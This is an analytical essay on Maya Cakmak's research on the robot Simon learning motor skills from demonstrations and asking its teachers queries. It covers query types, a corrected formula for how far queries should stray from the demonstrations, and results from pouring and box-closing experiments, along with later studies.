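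Her method uses keyframes, the poses a teacher marks as the steps of a motion. The teacher moves Simon's arm to the first pose and says "Start like this," then marks each further pose with "Then move here" and the last with "Finish like this." Simon ignores the movement in between. People learning a task had mostly asked about single steps. A question about a keyframe should also make sense to the teacher, who chose it.

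After several demonstrations, Simon groups the matching keyframes, for example all the starting poses. It records each pose relative to the target, such as the cup it is filling, and describes each group by its average and its spread. To perform the skill, it needs a pose from every group that its arm can reach. If the groups are narrow, it may find no reachable pose when the target moves. Queries are supposed to widen the groups as far as the task allows.

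### How Simon composes each kind of query

In a label query, Simon tries poses beyond those it has seen. It changes only two keyframes at a time, because changing all of them would probably spoil the motion. It prefers new poses that it could reach for many positions of the target. Simon asks "Can I do the following?" and performs the whole motion. If the teacher says yes, it adds both new poses to their groups, and if the teacher says no, it puts them on a list of poses to avoid. It then rejects any candidate closer to a pose on this list than to the group's average.

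A "no" can therefore rule out a good pose along with the bad one. A partial label query avoids this. Simon tries the same two poses but stops at each one and asks, for instance, "Can I start like this?"

Simon holds the target in its left hand and performs the skill with its right arm. To make a demonstration query, it counts how many of its candidate poses the right arm could reach for each permitted position of the target. It then chooses the position with the lowest count, asks permission if that position is new, moves the target there, and requests a demonstration.

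A feature query is about the hand's position or its orientation at one keyframe. Simon doesn't ask about single dimensions, which would be hard for people to interpret. If the feature has varied a lot across the demonstrations, Simon asks whether it matters. If it has hardly varied, Simon asks whether it has to be this way. The threshold is roughly the smallest change a person would notice.

Simon asks first about the features that have varied most, because these are the most likely to be irrelevant, and Simon can immediately ignore a feature once it learns that the feature doesn't matter. Cakmak notes that the opposite order could also make sense, since Simon would gain more from learning that a feature it had always seen held constant was irrelevant. When a feature does matter but can vary, Simon then tries several values and asks, "Can it be this?"

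### How far to stray from the demonstrations

For label queries, Simon also has to decide how different the new poses should be. A pose near the average is probably acceptable but teaches Simon little. One far away would widen the group a lot, but it is probably wrong. Cakmak combines the two considerations by multiplying them:

usefulness of a pose = probability that it is valid × variance it would add

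Suppose Simon's hand started 20 centimeters from the cup in one demonstration and 30 in the other. The average is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. If Simon tried 26 centimeters, a yes would reduce the standard deviation to about 4, because it would add another example near the middle. At 60 centimeters, a yes would raise it to 17, but a yes is extremely unlikely because 60 is seven standard deviations from the average. The product is highest about 9.4 centimeters from the average, at just under 16 or just over 34 centimeters. A yes at either distance would raise the standard deviation to 6.

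The thesis gives a general formula for the best distance. Let M be the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a pose is from the average in units of the group's own spread. In one dimension, M is the number of standard deviations, squared. If the group has n poses, a new one multiplies the variance by

n/(n + 1) × (1 + M/(n + 1))

and the probability of the pose is proportional to e^(−M/2). The usefulness is then highest at M = 3 + 1/n. With two demonstrations M is 3.5, which is about 1.9 standard deviations, as in the example.

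However, Simon's poses have six dimensions, three for position and three for orientation, and the proof contains an error that matters there. In several dimensions, Cakmak measures variance by the determinant of the covariance matrix, a single number that combines the spread in all directions. An extra example multiplies the estimated variance in every direction by n/(n + 1), so in six dimensions this factor enters the determinant six times. The proof includes it only once, which is correct only in one dimension. For d dimensions the best distance is

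M = 2 + (n + 1) × [((n + 1)/n)^d − 1]

This correction is a new calculation, not one from the thesis. With one dimension, it again gives 3 + 1/n. With six dimensions and two demonstrations, it gives about 33 instead of 3.5, or 5.8 standard deviations instead of 1.9. As the number of demonstrations grows, the corrected six-dimensional value approaches 8, while the thesis's value approaches 3.

At the distance the thesis uses, a yes answer after two demonstrations would increase the variance by 44% in the direction Simon tried but reduce it by a third in each of the other five directions. The determinant would fall by about 80%, so the answer would make the skill less general by the thesis's measure.

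The formula is probably a poor guide when there are so few demonstrations, and its result doesn't mean that Simon should have moved its hand 5.8 standard deviations away, where a pose would almost never be valid. Two poses lie on a line, so they don't define a spread in six dimensions. The determinant is then zero unless the software adds some variation in the other directions.

Cakmak tested her formula in a simulation with two dimensions, where the error is smaller. The corrected value there is 5.75 for two poses and approaches 4 with more. Her distance worked best of the four strategies she compared, but a larger one led to faster learning when the initial estimate was poor. Simon therefore multiplied M by up to three for keyframes far from the target, which brings M closer to the corrected value. The error means that she had not shown the distance of Simon's queries to be optimal, but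 it doesn't undermine her experiment with the robot, because that tested the queries Simon actually made.

### Pouring and closing a box

The experiment used two skills. For pouring, Simon had to tip a ping-pong ball from one cup into another. For closing a box, it had to push a hinged lid up and over without knocking the box away. Simon's left hand could hold the target in nine ways: at the center, one step from it in any of six directions, or at the center but rotated in or out.

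Six people with no expertise in teaching Simon taught it both skills without queries. They watched an instructional video, practiced, and then had five minutes per skill to give as many demonstrations as they could. The person whose skill succeeded most often would win $15. To test the queries, the experimenter gave Simon two demonstrations and spent the rest of the five minutes answering one kind of query.

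Cakmak measured coverage (the share of 50 target positions in which Simon could carry out the skill at all) and success (the share of five test positions in which the skill worked). The last row of the table comes from a later chapter, in which she taught both skills herself without queries.

| Teaching | Pouring: coverage | Pouring: success | Closing: coverage | Closing: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
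| Six novices, no queries | 64% | 13% | 64% | 53% |
| Label queries | 94% | 60% | 88% | 80% |
| Partial label queries | 96% | 60% | 86% | 100% |
| Demonstration queries | 100% | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| Feature queries | 94% | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| Expert, no queries | 94% | 80% | 88% | 100% |

Teaching with any of the four kinds of query worked far better than teaching by novices, and Cakmak concluded that queries improve both coverage and success. But an expert gave the first two demonstrations and answered the queries, and an expert who received no queries did just as well, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the queries from the benefit of expertise. It would have helped to have novices answer the queries, and to measure what Simon could do after the expert's first two demonstrations alone.

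Queries may help novices. Two of the six never moved the target, although they had practiced the commands to move it. Two others moved it once at the beginning and left it there, and one of them reported looking for the position that made demonstrating easiest. A demonstration query corrects this because Simon itself moves the target.

Other mistakes would be harder to fix with queries. Some novices left out a keyframe that would have steered the arm around an obstacle, so Simon's arms collided. Some used different numbers of keyframes from one demonstration to the next. Simon then merged separate steps and didn't tip the cup far enough. Label and feature queries can adjust existing keyframes but can't add a missing one.

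Much of the improvement was also possible without queries. Cakmak gave six other novices a short video with tips, such as moving the target between demonstrations and watching for collisions. Their coverage averaged 84% for pouring and 79% for closing the box, roughly two-thirds of the way from the first group to the expert. Success rose to 53% and 67%. One of the six matched the expert on both skills. But the tips slowed people down, and they gave about two fewer demonstrations in the five minutes.

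The differences between kinds of query are small, and each result comes from a single lesson. Demonstration queries had the best coverage for both skills, but they led the next best by only two of the 50 positions for pouring and four for closing the box. Cakmak did not find this lead surprising, because Simon chose its demonstration queries to make more target positions reachable, which is what coverage measures. In the success tests, where a single test accounts for 20 percentage points, demonstration and feature queries tied.

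So there is only weak evidence that demonstration queries teach a robot more than the other types of query. There is no evidence here that feature queries do, though most teachers had considered them the smartest.

Demonstration queries were also faster than the earlier experiment had suggested. In five minutes, Simon made six for pouring and five for closing the box. It made the same number of feature queries and only one more label query per skill. An expert probably demonstrates faster than most people, though. Simon made only one fewer partial label query per skill than full label queries, and each gave it two answers instead of one, but coverage was about the same.

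### Advice first, then queries

Cakmak wanted to combine the tips and the queries because they have different weaknesses. People often follow advice imperfectly, and those who wrongly believe they have followed it test the robot less. Queries don't have this problem, but the robot needs more of them if it hasn't seen a positive example. Cakmak and Thomaz calculated that for a rule over six two-valued features, such a robot needs between 10 and 64 questions in the worst case, instead of six.

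In the on-screen test where people gave the two recommended examples before inviting queries, Cakmak and Thomaz found that all ten people taught the exact rule, because they kept inviting queries until Simon had none left. Their lessons were as short as possible, or nearly.

That result applies to a rule that teachers could state exactly. Nobody can write down the exact rule for pouring, so there is no shortest lesson to compare with. Cakmak also did not test advice and queries together on movements. She suggested that the robot could give the advice itself during the lesson, for example by asking for a demonstration as different as possible from the last one.

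She also left open how a robot should combine several kinds of query in one lesson. It might request demonstrations from a fast teacher and labels from a slow one. It could also perform a skill twice and ask which version was better, since people may find that easier than judging a single attempt. She also thought teachers should be able to volunteer information while demonstrating, such as that the cup must stay level, without waiting for a question.

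### Tests since 2012

In *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries* (2018), Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova tested combinations of queries on a robot learning to recognize food and drink. The robot could request an example of a snack, ask what an object was, or ask once which features helped tell the objects apart. In a lunchbox-packing task, its performance leveled off after about 20 questions with strategies designed to combine these queries, compared with about 40 with strategies that used only one kind.

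A robot that chose its queries at random improved sharply once it happened to ask about features. This supports Cakmak and Thomaz's advice to prefer feature queries, at least for recognizing objects. But one of the researchers acted as the teacher, so the study doesn't show how well other people would answer.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, used the same clue as Simon's feature queries: how much a feature varies across demonstrations. High variation may mean that the feature is unimportant or that the teacher neglected it. A language model first filters out features that are probably irrelevant. The robot then names the feature in question and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

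Twelve people tried this by guiding a real arm that carried a mug. On average, their new demonstrations improved what the robot had learned only when the robot named the neglected feature, such as the distance to a laptop, and not when it gave no guidance or just showed its current motion. The differences between these conditions were significant (p<0.001), but the improvement was only 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot always named the right feature, so the experiment with people didn't test how well it can identify that feature.

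In October, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested the kind of comparison that Cakmak had proposed. Twelve people watched pairs of simulated motions and chose the better one. Telling them which feature to focus on improved what the robot learned (p<0.001) and made the questions easier to answer (p=0.002).

These participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 in a separate group that had moved a real arm, but overall workload did not differ significantly. They also did not significantly prefer the questions that named a feature. Some found the hint helpful, while others wanted to weigh all the features themselves.
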